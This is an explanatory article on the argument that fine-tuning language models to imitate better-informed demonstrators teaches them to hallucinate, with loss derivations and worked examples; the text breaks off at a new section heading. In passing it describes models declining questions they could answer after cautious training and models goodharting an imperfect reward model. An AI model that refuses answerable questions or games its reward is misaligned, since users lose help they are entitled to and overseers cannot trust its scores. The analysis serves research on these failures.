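# The argument that imitating better-informed demonstrators teaches language models to hallucinate

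## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements, called hallucinations, fluently and without any sign of doubt. One proposed cause is a routine stage of training in which a model learns to copy answers that people wrote. Those people often know things that the model doesn't, so the model may learn a general habit of asserting things it has no grounds for. The researcher Leo Gao made this argument in 2021, and John Schulman of OpenAI brought it to a wide audience in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The same month, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) expanded the talk into an argument for reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, as the remedy.

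### Learning to copy

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until those probabilities fit a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

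A pretrained model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. Goldberg points out that, given a question, it may generate an answer, more questions, or a remark that this is an important question somebody once raised. All of these can follow a question in ordinary writing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. Developers collect prompts, obtain a good answer to each, and train the pretrained model further on these pairs, still by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, gathered about 13,000 training prompts with written answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them for 16 passes over the data. By the usual statistical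 test, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but people preferred the results of longer training.

The demonstrator is the person or model that supplies the answers. In reinforcement learning, training a system to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions is called behavior cloning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) applies that term to SFT, where the actions are the tokens of the written answer.

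The quantity that SFT makes as small as it can, its loss, is short enough to write out. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives it in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_i$ is the demonstrator's answer to it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that exact answer after that prompt. Since the model works token by token, this probability is a product with one factor for each token:

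$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The minus sign and the logarithm turn high probability into low loss. An answer to which the model gives probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, one with probability 0.5 costs about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and training starts from the pretrained parameters, so the model begins with whatever it learned before.

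The formula contains prompts, the demonstrator's words and the model's probabilities for those words. It has no term for whether an answer is true or whether the model could have worked it out. For example, the training questions might include "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is Benedict located?" The second comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and its recorded answer is Hubbard County. Their pretrained model put Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas. The loss has the same form for both questions, and reducing it makes the demonstrator's answer more probable. A demonstrator who looked Benedict up has "hidden information", which is in neither the prompt nor the model, and nothing in the training pair indicates this.

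The model's knowledge does affect the loss indirectly, through $p_\theta$. "Paris" starts out probable, so its loss is low, while "Hubbard County" starts out improbable, so its loss is high and it produces a larger update to the parameters. But the loss is also high when the model has the right answer and would have phrased it differently, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar fact from unfamiliar wording. Goldberg also considers the phrasing problem, and doubts that it matters much, given how well SFT works in practice.

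The argument also applies to pretraining. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes pretraining as imitation too, with the same objective of making recorded text probable, and people who write web pages also know things that their readers can't infer from the preceding sentence. SFT differs in that the model copies one kind of text, direct answers to direct questions, just before people start asking it questions.

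### Learning from scores

Instead of imitating a written answer, a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Goldberg uses the term for any method with an external scoring function, whatever the algorithm, and the argument needs this broad sense.

Having a person score every chatbot answer during training is slow and expensive, so RL from human feedback uses a second model to do the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues did this as follows, starting from the model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

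1. They sampled between four and nine answers to a prompt, and contractors ranked them.
2. They trained a reward model on the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training fits the difference between two answers' numbers to the odds that a contractor prefers one to the other: equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means a preference about 88% of the time.
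3. They let the language model answer fresh prompts, scored those answers with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here the answer $y$ comes from the model in training, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and such answers, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before this stage. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from $p_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model trained to score well without this penalty will find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

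This objective has no term for knowledge or truth either. The reward represents the preferences of contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. SFT shifts the model towards someone else's words, while RL changes how likely it is to give each of its own answers, so it can learn that some of them are bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, describes a related limit of imitation, which can teach whatever a person can demonstrate but not what a person can only judge.

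### Flat answers, hedges and refusals

For this argument, a hallucination is a false statement made as if it were known. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, including "03-07" (3 July), although his birthday is in autumn.

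Suppose the model had replied "possibly early July, but I'm not sure". That is just as far from the truth, but the reader has a warning, and this kind of reply is a hedge. "I don't know" is an abstention, which contains no false claim about the birthday at all. Only the bare "03-07" is a hallucination in the sense above. (There is also the reply "sometime in autumn", which is vague, true and more useful than any of the others. A model that knows a little can often retreat to something it does know.)

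Many published error rates count two of these replies as the same. A simple accuracy score gives zero to both the flat wrong date and "I don't know". A fact-checker who ignores hedges will mark "possibly early July" as false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, object to the second practice because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. They would test a hedge only where it makes a checkable statement, such as "X is 70% likely".

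Even then, one answer can't show whether a 70% claim was accurate, since the claim is compatible with X being false. Testing it takes many answers, which can show whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

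A model can be perfectly calibrated about a stranger's birthday without having any information about it, by giving each of the 365 dates an equal probability. The confidence expressed in a model's words can also differ from the probabilities it computes. If the software picks one date at random from that even distribution and prints it without qualification, the reader sees a flat assertion even though the model's internal probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

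The words "as if it were known" refer to what the model knows, which nobody can observe directly. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured whether statements were true instead of measuring honesty. Gekhman and colleagues used a behavioral test. They put each question to Google's pretrained PaLM 2 model 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and sometimes sampling at random. If no attempt gave the right answer, they classed the question as unknown, and otherwise as known to some degree. Of the questions in their collection, 36% were unknown, and the model's most probable answer was right every time for 24%. The remaining 40% lay in between, so for a large minority of questions it is unclear whether the model knows the answer. The unknown label is fairly reliable, since accuracy on the unknown questions never rose above 3.2% after fine-tuning on other questions. But a model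 could still know a fact that no prompt in the test brought out.

### Three measurements under one name

Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for any claim that the source document doesn't support, even a true one, and later work widened it to false statements in general. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting ambiguity with a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if judged against the passage, but correct if judged against the world.

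*HalluLens* (2025), a set of benchmarks, uses the training data as one reference point, so a statement that was true when the training text appeared but is now out of date doesn't count as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in scores across benchmarks partly reflect different definitions of hallucination. Three measurements matter most for the argument about imitation.

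**False answers to unknown questions** are the kind of hallucination closest to what Gao, Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured them directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from the pretrained model and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or said "I don't know" at each level of unfamiliarity. This method can show whether a model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

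**Lost answers to known questions.** Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could answer before. Their main measure is accuracy on a test set. The test set also includes unknown questions, but the model fails those before and after fine-tuning, so nearly all changes in the score come from the known ones. The score doesn't change if the model goes from saying "I don't know" to stating a confident falsehood on an unknown question, because both score zero. They did count refusals separately in a side experiment that used "I don't know" as a training answer. When the model loses an answer, it may still hold the fact but produce something else, which looks like a habit of guessing, or it may have forgotten the fact, which doesn't. They mention both explanations but deliberately don't separate them.

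Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean making up information that a supplied text doesn't support. They measure it on what they call closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a document or answering questions about it. GPT-3 hallucinated in 41% of cases on these tasks, and InstructGPT, after both stages of fine-tuning, did so in 21%.

A dispute over that last measure began almost at once. A reader commenting under Goldberg's essay pointed to a chart in the InstructGPT paper that appears to contradict the argument. It shows the model with SFT alone hallucinating less than both GPT-3 and the versions that had also gone through RL. But the chart covers closed-domain tasks, in which the demonstrator and the model work from the same text, so the demonstrator has little hidden information to pass on. Goldberg had limited the argument to what he calls knowledge-seeking questions, which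 the model must answer from facts it has stored, and he thought SFT very effective for tasks grounded in a text. The chart refutes the claim that SFT increases every kind of hallucination, but it gives almost no evidence about questions that require facts the model lacks.

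## The argument as Gao, Schulman and Goldberg stated it

The earliest version of the argument covered any system that learns by copying people, and its main example was not about trivia. Goldberg later restricted the argument to knowledge-seeking questions.

### Gao: a copy that doesn't ask

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a short 2021 LessWrong post, considers a person and a model that can both ask questions before they act. The person may know more than the model. In Gao's example, the person has more common sense and rarely needs to ask about such things, so the model should ask more often than the person does. Behavior cloning instead trains it to ask only as often as the person did.

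Suppose the demonstrations come from a help desk technician who can see on a second screen which printer each customer owns. The technician gives the right instructions without asking about the printer. A model trained only on the written messages learns to give instructions without asking too, but it can't see the second screen. It has to pick a plausible printer and give instructions for that one as confidently as the technician did. Gao describes the general case similarly, with the model in effect guessing the missing information and then acting as if it had observed it.

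Developers could in theory prevent this by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt. Gao thinks this is impractical because people rely on so much that they never state. He thinks the worst part of the problem is that the method "fails silently". If developers forget something, the model guesses without giving any sign that information is missing.

Gao uses "miscalibrated" rather than "overconfident" in his title because a model can also know more than its demonstrator. Such a model will collect information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so its decision is as poor as the demonstrator's. Gao considers this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes effort and could lead people to underestimate the model. A model could also have both faults, in different subjects.

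Imitation can teach a model to hallucinate even when the model has all the facts the demonstrator has. Gao imagines that both can use a calculator, with a small penalty for each use. A person who is good at mental arithmetic works out 17 × 24 and writes 408 without it. A model that is worse at arithmetic should use the calculator more often than the person did, but imitation trains it not to. This case casts doubt on the exemption that Goldberg later made for tasks grounded in a text. A demonstrator who reads a long contract better than the model can will write a summary that the model couldn't have worked out, even though every relevant fact is in the prompt. The exemption probably holds for easy documents and weakens as they get harder.

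Gao wrote that the problem "definitely happens in GPT-2/3 currently", and he expected it to persist in superhuman models because the objective gives no incentive for calibration. He cited the literature on hallucination, which shows that those models made things up, but not that they did so because the people who wrote their training text knew more than the models did. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were pretrained models, so Gao's claim covers pretraining as well as fine-tuning, whereas Schulman and Goldberg both blamed fine-tuning.

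He argues in one sentence that reinforcement learning (RL) pushes towards calibration, because an agent that is consistently too confident, or not confident enough, earns less reward than a calibrated one. He then warns about "goodharting", where a system scores well on an imperfect measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. Training that starts with imitation and finishes with RL could have the problems of either method, both or neither.

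Gao also saw a problem with the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RL, the $\beta$ term in InstructGPT's objective. It penalizes a repair to calibration as much as any other change of the same size. Lowering $\beta$ makes both the repair and goodharting easier. He therefore doubted that adjusting the coefficient would be enough, and hoped for a different penalty that would be small for repairs to calibration and large for other changes.

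### Schulman: stored facts and a function that reads them

OpenAI (2022) published the diagnosis before Schulman's talk, in half a sentence of its post introducing ChatGPT. The post gave three reasons why plausible but false answers were hard to fix: there was no source of truth during RL training, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer, and supervised training misled the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", which differs from what the demonstrator knows. Schulman is listed first in the post's acknowledgments. The post also cites a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton, so Gao and Schulman had worked together by then, but this doesn't establish whether or how the argument passed between them.

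Schulman (2023) gave the full version of the argument on 19 April 2023 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture of about an hour at the University of California, Berkeley. He had cofounded OpenAI and, as Manke wrote in introducing an interview with him for the university, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, published a detailed account of the lecture.

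Schulman divided hallucinations roughly into two types. The first is pattern completion, in which the model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise in the prompt, or continues with a mistake it made earlier. The second is a wrong guess. He explained hallucination by treating the pretrained model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as links between things. For example, "Star Wars" might have a link marked "genre" leading to "science fiction". In this picture, fine-tuning learns a function that operates on the graph and puts the results into words.

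Schulman illustrated this with two training questions. The first is "What is the genre of Star Wars?", with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already links Star Wars to Sci-Fi, the model learns to look up the fact and state it, which is a behavior rather than a new fact.

The second question asks for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". Suppose that this link is missing from the graph. Training on the demonstrator's correct answer makes the model more likely to say "Solo", but a function that looks up a link and reports it can't produce that answer here. The model learns to answer even though it doesn't know, so a developer can teach a model to make things up by training it only on true statements.

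The answer in this example is a little easier to guess than most would be, since anyone could get "Solo" from the question. The example therefore shows clearly how training rewards guessing. A model that fills gaps with a plausible title gives this answer some probability before it has learned the fact, while a model that outputs "I don't know" gives it almost none.

Schulman also describes the opposite fault, in which fine-tuning can teach a model to withhold what it knows. The Decoder gives the cause as training with "incorrect answers". Schulman probably meant answers like "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered, since a wrong film title would teach the model to say something false, not to withhold what it knows. Goldberg describes a fault of this kind, in which a model trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. The complaint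 about excessive caution in OpenAI's post is similar. Neither source records Schulman's words, so this reading is an inference.

Both faults would disappear if the training answers matched the contents of the graph. But the people who write and judge those answers usually don't know what the graph contains. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers, as with Alpaca, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one.

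Schulman's remedy uses both kinds of training. Language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Developers can therefore write demonstrations in which the speaker expresses doubt, challenges a false premise or admits an error, and behavior cloning will teach the model how to do these things. Imitation won't teach it *when* to do them, because that depends on what the model knows. Schulman proposed using reinforcement learning to find these "behavioral boundaries" between asserting and hedging. He included retrieval, in which the model looks things up and cites sources, as another part of the solution.

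Schulman didn't claim that OpenAI had already achieved this. Its reward model didn't accurately measure how much better one answer was than another. In another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, he called the whole method a chain of approximations (Schulman, 2023).

One reader commented under Goldberg's essay that Schulman's lecture had referred to "small scale fine-tuning", which the reader took to mean adjusting only the last layer or last few layers. The reader thought the argument made sense in that case, because the graph would stay fixed. But if training changes all the parameters, the reader objected, it also adds facts to the graph and so resembles pretraining, "where we agree the model does not exhibit any 'learning to lie' behavior". Another commenter agreed that training on the "Solo" example would make "Solo" more likely next time,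 which is what everybody wants.

The last point is correct, but it concerns only the question in the training data. The objection succeeds if the model stores "Solo" and learns nothing else from the example. If the same update also makes the model more likely to answer questions about films it has never come across, the new fact doesn't undo the harm. Not everyone would agree that pretraining is harmless, either, since Gao had said GPT-3 had this same problem. Still, the reader had found a gap in the argument. Describing the model as a function that reads from a fixed graph assumes that fine-tuning changes the function much more than the graph, and that assumption needs to be tested by measurement.

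### Goldberg: memorizing or generalizing

Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, had wondered for some time why anyone would use reinforcement learning on language models when supervised training was so much easier. His essay was online by 22 April. He says it mostly repeats Schulman's argument "in more words" and adds points that he was sure Schulman had thought of but left out. The essay's conclusion is much stronger than the one The Decoder attributes to Schulman.

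Before Schulman's talk, Goldberg had found one argument for RL that convinced him. If a learner sees only correct examples, a careless or hostile teacher can leave out the important ones, and the learner will settle on a wrong rule that fits everything it has seen. The learner can avoid this if it can try its own answers and the teacher truthfully tells it which are wrong. Goldberg still accepts this argument, which doesn't involve hidden information, but he thinks the one from the talk may matter more for models that answer questions.

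Goldberg distinguishes text-grounded, knowledge-seeking and creative queries. Creative queries, such as a request for a story, don't aim at truth. His argument concerns only knowledge-seeking queries, such as "What are common causes of flu". When the model already has the answer, supervised training links the question to it, as the developer wants, and with luck encourages the same steps for similar questions. When the model lacks the answer, training still links them, and Goldberg sees two possible results.

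**The model may memorize the pair.** This adds one fact about Han Solo to its stored knowledge. It does no harm but achieves little, because the aim of fine-tuning a chatbot is for it to answer questions the demonstrators never saw, not just the few thousand in its training data.

**The model may instead generalize from the pair.** Knowing one film's title doesn't help it work out another's, or which county the town of Benedict is in. It can carry over only the form of the "Solo" example, which is a specific answer given without hesitation. A model that answers other questions outside its knowledge this way has learned, in Goldberg's words, to "make stuff up".

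So the better the training works, in the sense of reaching beyond its own examples, the more harm these pairs do. This is Goldberg's main addition to Schulman's version, and it answers a question that another reader left under the essay: how can a model learn to lie from true answers? ("Lie" is Goldberg's word, and a misleading one. A liar believes something else. The model he describes has no grounds either way, which is closer to bluffing.)

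Both outcomes could occur in the same update, though, with the model memorizing "Solo" and becoming slightly more likely to bluff. The model could also learn to bluff only on questions that resemble the unfamiliar ones. Goldberg doesn't say how many unknown questions the training data must contain before these effects become noticeable.

Another commenter noticed that arithmetic fits his scheme badly. A request to add two long numbers looks like a knowledge-seeking query, but the commenter had heard of fine-tuning that improved a model's arithmetic. Fine-tuning on sums can teach a method that applies to new cases. The argument is therefore strongest for arbitrary facts, like names, dates and places, where learning one doesn't help with the next, and weaker for skills, which the model may partly acquire from the demonstrator.

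Goldberg concludes that developers "must use RL" for knowledge-seeking queries. He says that this argument, unlike his earlier ones, "provably holds", but the essay contains no proof. Whether the model memorizes or generalizes depends on how neural networks learn, and nobody can settle that by reasoning from the loss alone.

Goldberg's case for RL is more cautious than the word "must" suggests. He says a model may at first guess some answers correctly and learn to keep guessing, but made-up answers are usually wrong, so in the long run they score badly and the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain. It can't learn to abstain if it never says "I don't know", because RL then has no such answer to reward. Goldberg would therefore teach the phrase by supervised training before switching to RL, a division similar to Schulman's. He suggests a high score for correct answers, a fairly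 low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but warns that the balance is hard to get right and that the model may abstain too often.

The argument soon appeared in research papers. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues cited both Gao and Goldberg and described the idea as something people had often conjectured. Kang and colleagues cited Schulman's lecture, as did *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

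### The argument in five premises

None of the three authors set the argument out in numbered steps. Put together, their versions come to this:

1. Some of the demonstrator's answers state facts that the model lacks.
2. Training makes the model more likely to state those facts anyway, because a lower loss requires only that the demonstrator's words become more probable.
3. What carries over from these examples to new questions is the habit of answering, since the facts themselves don't apply there.
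4. The model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer, and training can make use of it.
5. Scoring the model's own answers ties assertion to that signal, so that the model asserts when the signal is strong and hedges or abstains when it is weak.

Premises 1 to 3 are the diagnosis, and premises 4 and 5 are the cure. The authors commit themselves to them to different degrees.

| Premise | Gao | Schulman, as The Decoder reports him | Goldberg |
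|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model lacks some of the facts | May happen, and so may the reverse | Happens, because the people writing answers rarely know what the model knows | Developers can't avoid it |
| 2. Training favors stating them anyway | Asserts it | Asserts it | Asserts it |
| 3. The habit carries over | Takes it for granted, since a good copy acts like the demonstrator everywhere | Asserts it | Asserts it only if the model generalizes |
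| 4. The model has a usable signal | Presupposes it | Thinks it likely, for simple questions | Presupposes it |
| 5. Scoring ties assertion to the signal | True of the objective, doubtful with the usual penalty | Possible, with many open problems | True in the long run, and RL is required |

The first two premises need little defense because Gekhman and colleagues found many unknown questions and premise 2 follows from the loss function. The diagnosis therefore depends mostly on the claim that the habit carries over, which Gao and Schulman treat as settled and Goldberg makes conditional.

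Imitation could cause hallucination even if RL couldn't fix it. If a model had no signal of when it doesn't know something, copying a better-informed person could still have taught it to make up answers, but scoring its answers could only make it more or less cautious across whole classes of questions. RL could also reduce hallucination that imitation didn't cause. Models might make up answers because the web pages they learned from are full of confident assertions, with fine-tuning adding nothing to the tendency, and a well-designed reward might still reduce it. A fall in hallucination after RL therefore doesn't show that imitation was the cause.

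Goldberg's claim that *only* RL will work depends on a further premise, which he states in passing, that developers don't know what the model knows and so can't keep unknown facts out of the demonstrations. That fairly described how people assembled training data in 2023, but developers can learn a good deal about what a model knows by questioning it before they train it, as Gekhman and colleagues did. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build training data. Their most effective method rewrites the answers to keep only claims that the pretrained model can recall consistently. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers reduced factual hallucinations in two small models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, and largely preserved their general abilities. Becker and colleagues take this as confirmation that training on answers beyond the model's knowledge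 drives hallucination. If they are right, the result supports Goldberg's diagnosis but counts against his claim that RL is necessary.

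## Why copying a better-informed demonstrator produces confident guesses

The second premise, that training favors stating facts the model lacks, can be derived from the loss function in a few lines of algebra. The same derivation shows how often a perfect copy of the demonstrator would guess, and why a model that could perfectly detect which facts it lacks would guess just as often.

### The best possible copy

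Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the answer and $h$ the hidden information. The demonstrator has both $x$ and $h$, and gives answer $a$ with probability $P(a \mid x, h)$. The model has only $x$, so it must use the same probabilities, $q(a \mid x)$, whatever $h$ happens to be. Over many demonstrations, its average loss on a prompt is

$$-\sum_h P(h \mid x)\sum_a P(a \mid x,h)\log q(a \mid x) = -\sum_a P(a \mid x)\log q(a \mid x)$$

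where

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(a \mid x,h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

By Gibbs' inequality, this loss is smallest when $q(a \mid x)$ equals $P(a \mid x)$. The best imitator therefore gives each answer to $x$ as often as the demonstrator does, averaged over everything the demonstrator might have known.

$P(h \mid x)$ describes a group of questions that the model can't distinguish, so $h$ has a probability even though Benedict is always in Hubbard County. Of the small towns that rarely appear in the model's training data, some are in Texas, some in Washington, and so on.

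We could also produce answers with exactly these probabilities by drawing a value of $h$ at random from $P(h \mid x)$ and then answering as the demonstrator would after observing it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out this equivalence in *Shaking the foundations*, and Gao's argument also uses it. They identify the procedure as Thompson sampling, an established method for choosing actions under uncertainty. A network doesn't need to carry out the two steps, but its answers have the same probabilities as if it had. The demonstrator sounds sure because it has seen $h$, and the network sounds equally sure even though it has, in effect, drawn its value of $h$ at random.

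Research on imitation in games and robotics had reached the same result. Weihs, Jain and colleagues proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) that a student copying a teacher with privileged information learns the teacher's average behavior, and they call the resulting difference the "imitation gap". In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the agent sees only the nearby squares. A sensible agent would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. But the teacher never has to search, so the agent that copies it best steps left or right with equal probability until it happens to come near an end.

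Averaging does less damage when the action is a number. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline prices set by experts who know about seasonal events missing from the data. The paper's best imitator, which minimizes squared error, charges the expected price given the information in the data. If an expert charges 100 in a quiet week and 300 in a festival week, and the two are equally likely, the imitator charges 200, a compromise that is wrong in both weeks. A language model can't average Texas and Washington, so it names one of them.

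Training can't close this gap, however long it runs. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, give an exact breakdown for language models that learn from a better-informed teacher. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(\cdot \mid x,h)\,\|\,q)\big] = I(a;h \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q)\big]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $I(a;h \mid x)$ is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information $h$ gives about the demonstrator's answer beyond what the prompt gives. Training can reduce the last term to zero, but $I(a;h \mid x)$ stays the same whatever the model does.

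Feng and colleagues also construct a task on which the informed teacher always succeeds and a student that copies it exactly learns nothing. The student's chance of success stays at $2^{1-T}$, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, so for an 11-token answer it is about 1 in 1,000. Accurate demonstrations therefore do not by themselves guarantee that a student copying them will be accurate.

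### Twenty possible answers

Suppose that for each question in a certain class, a model assigns equal probability to 20 answers, one of which is right. The demonstrator answers 90% of these questions correctly and writes "I don't know" for the other 10%. The model can't tell which questions the demonstrator can't answer.

The best copy abstains 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 20 answers with equal probability, so it is right 4.5% of the time and wrong 85.5% of the time.

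A more cautious model might abstain 90% of the time and give each answer a probability of 0.5%. It would be wrong on only 9.5% of the questions. Most people would prefer it, but its loss is higher. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the average losses per question are:

$$\text{copy: } -0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.045 \approx 3.02$$

$$\text{cautious model: } -0.1\ln 0.9 - 0.9\ln 0.005 \approx 4.78$$

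Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would therefore push the cautious model towards guessing. A model that always abstained would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the answers the demonstrator wrote.

The difference of 1.76 nats comes entirely from the two abstention rates. It would be the same with 2 plausible answers or 2,000, so making the questions more obscure doesn't weaken the pressure to answer them. The copy's loss of 3.02 nats comes entirely from hidden information, with about 2.7 nats from not knowing which answer is right and about 0.3 from not knowing whether the demonstrator knew.

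These figures apply to new questions from the same class. On the training questions, a model can lower its loss further by memorizing the answers, as Goldberg said. The calculation gives the behavior with the lowest loss, and only experiments can show how closely a real network approaches it.

The result is also specific to learning from demonstrations by maximizing their likelihood. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that SFT shouldn't try to match the demonstrator's distribution of answers, because a user needs only one good answer. They prove that likelihood maximization can fail even when every demonstration is correct, and they give another method that learns from the same demonstrations without observing a score. Their method requires the rule for what counts as a good answer to be fairly simple. A long list of unrelated facts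 about towns is not, so the method probably offers little help with trivia, but it does show that SFT is not the only way to learn from demonstrations.

### Why a sense of ignorance doesn't help

It is tempting to think that a model would stop guessing if only it could tell when it was guessing. Suppose it has a perfect internal signal of how many answers remain plausible, and that the demonstrator still abstains on 10% of questions at every level. The best copy then behaves like this:

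| Answers the model finds equally plausible | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The abstention rate is the same in every row, even though the signal differs. The demonstrator's decision to abstain was independent of the model's signal, so a model that linked the two would predict the demonstrations less well and have a higher loss.

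In practice the demonstrator's gaps and the model's will overlap, since a town that few web pages mention is obscure to almost everyone. Suppose demonstrators abstain on 1% of the questions the model can answer and 10% of those it can't. The signal now helps to predict abstention, so the best copy uses it and abstains ten times as often on the questions the model can't answer, but it still answers 90% of them. Imitation teaches the model to abstain correctly only to the extent that what the demonstrator doesn't know matches what the model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues deliberately made the two match by removing claims that the model couldn't recall, which is why their method could work without changing the loss.

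Weihs and colleagues give an example in which the copy never takes a safe option. An agent faces a row of doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which the agent would have to discover by trial and error. One of the others, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A copy without this knowledge therefore picks at random among the doors that need no code. With 20 of these doors, it loses 1.8 per attempt on average, when it could have gained 1 by learning the code and opening the first door.

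The first door corresponds to saying "I don't know", an option with a modest payoff that the teacher never needed. Weihs and colleagues add that reinforcement learning (RL) after this imitation is worse than RL from scratch, because the agent must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. Goldberg's advice to teach a model the phrase "I don't know" before starting RL addresses the same difficulty. The remedy Weihs and colleagues propose compares the teacher with an auxiliary copy trained on the student's observations. The student mostly imitates where that copy can reproduce the teacher's choice and mostly learns from rewards elsewhere.

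### Calibrated probabilities and flat assertions

The best copy is perfectly calibrated in one sense. When it gives an answer a probability of 4.5%, the demonstrator writes that answer 4.5% of the time. Gao's claim that behavior cloning is miscalibrated is also right, because it refers to calibration in a different sense.

The copy's probabilities are predictions about what the demonstrator will write, but the sentence it writes, such as "Benedict is in Texas", is a claim about Benedict. In the example, flat statements like this are always right when the demonstrator makes them and right 5% of the time (4.5 out of every 90) when the copy does. A reader who has learned from well-informed people to trust that tone will be badly misled.

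Asking demonstrators to state their confidence doesn't solve the problem. If they write "I'm certain" in 30% of their answers on this class of questions, a model that imitates them perfectly will write it in 30% of its own. The probability it assigns to those words matches how often the demonstrators were certain, regardless of how often the model itself is right.

The figures so far assume that the software draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token instead, the same knowledge and the same training loss can produce either complete caution or constant guessing, depending on how the demonstrators phrased their answers. If the 20 answers all begin with different words, each of those words has a probability of 4.5%, so the software picks "I don't know", at 10%, and the model abstains on the whole class. But if every answer begins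 "It is in", that opening has a probability of 90%, so the software picks it and the model then has to name a place. Full sentences are normal in chatbot demonstrations, so constant guessing seems more likely, although "I don't know" can also share its first word with an answer.

### When the demonstrator knows less

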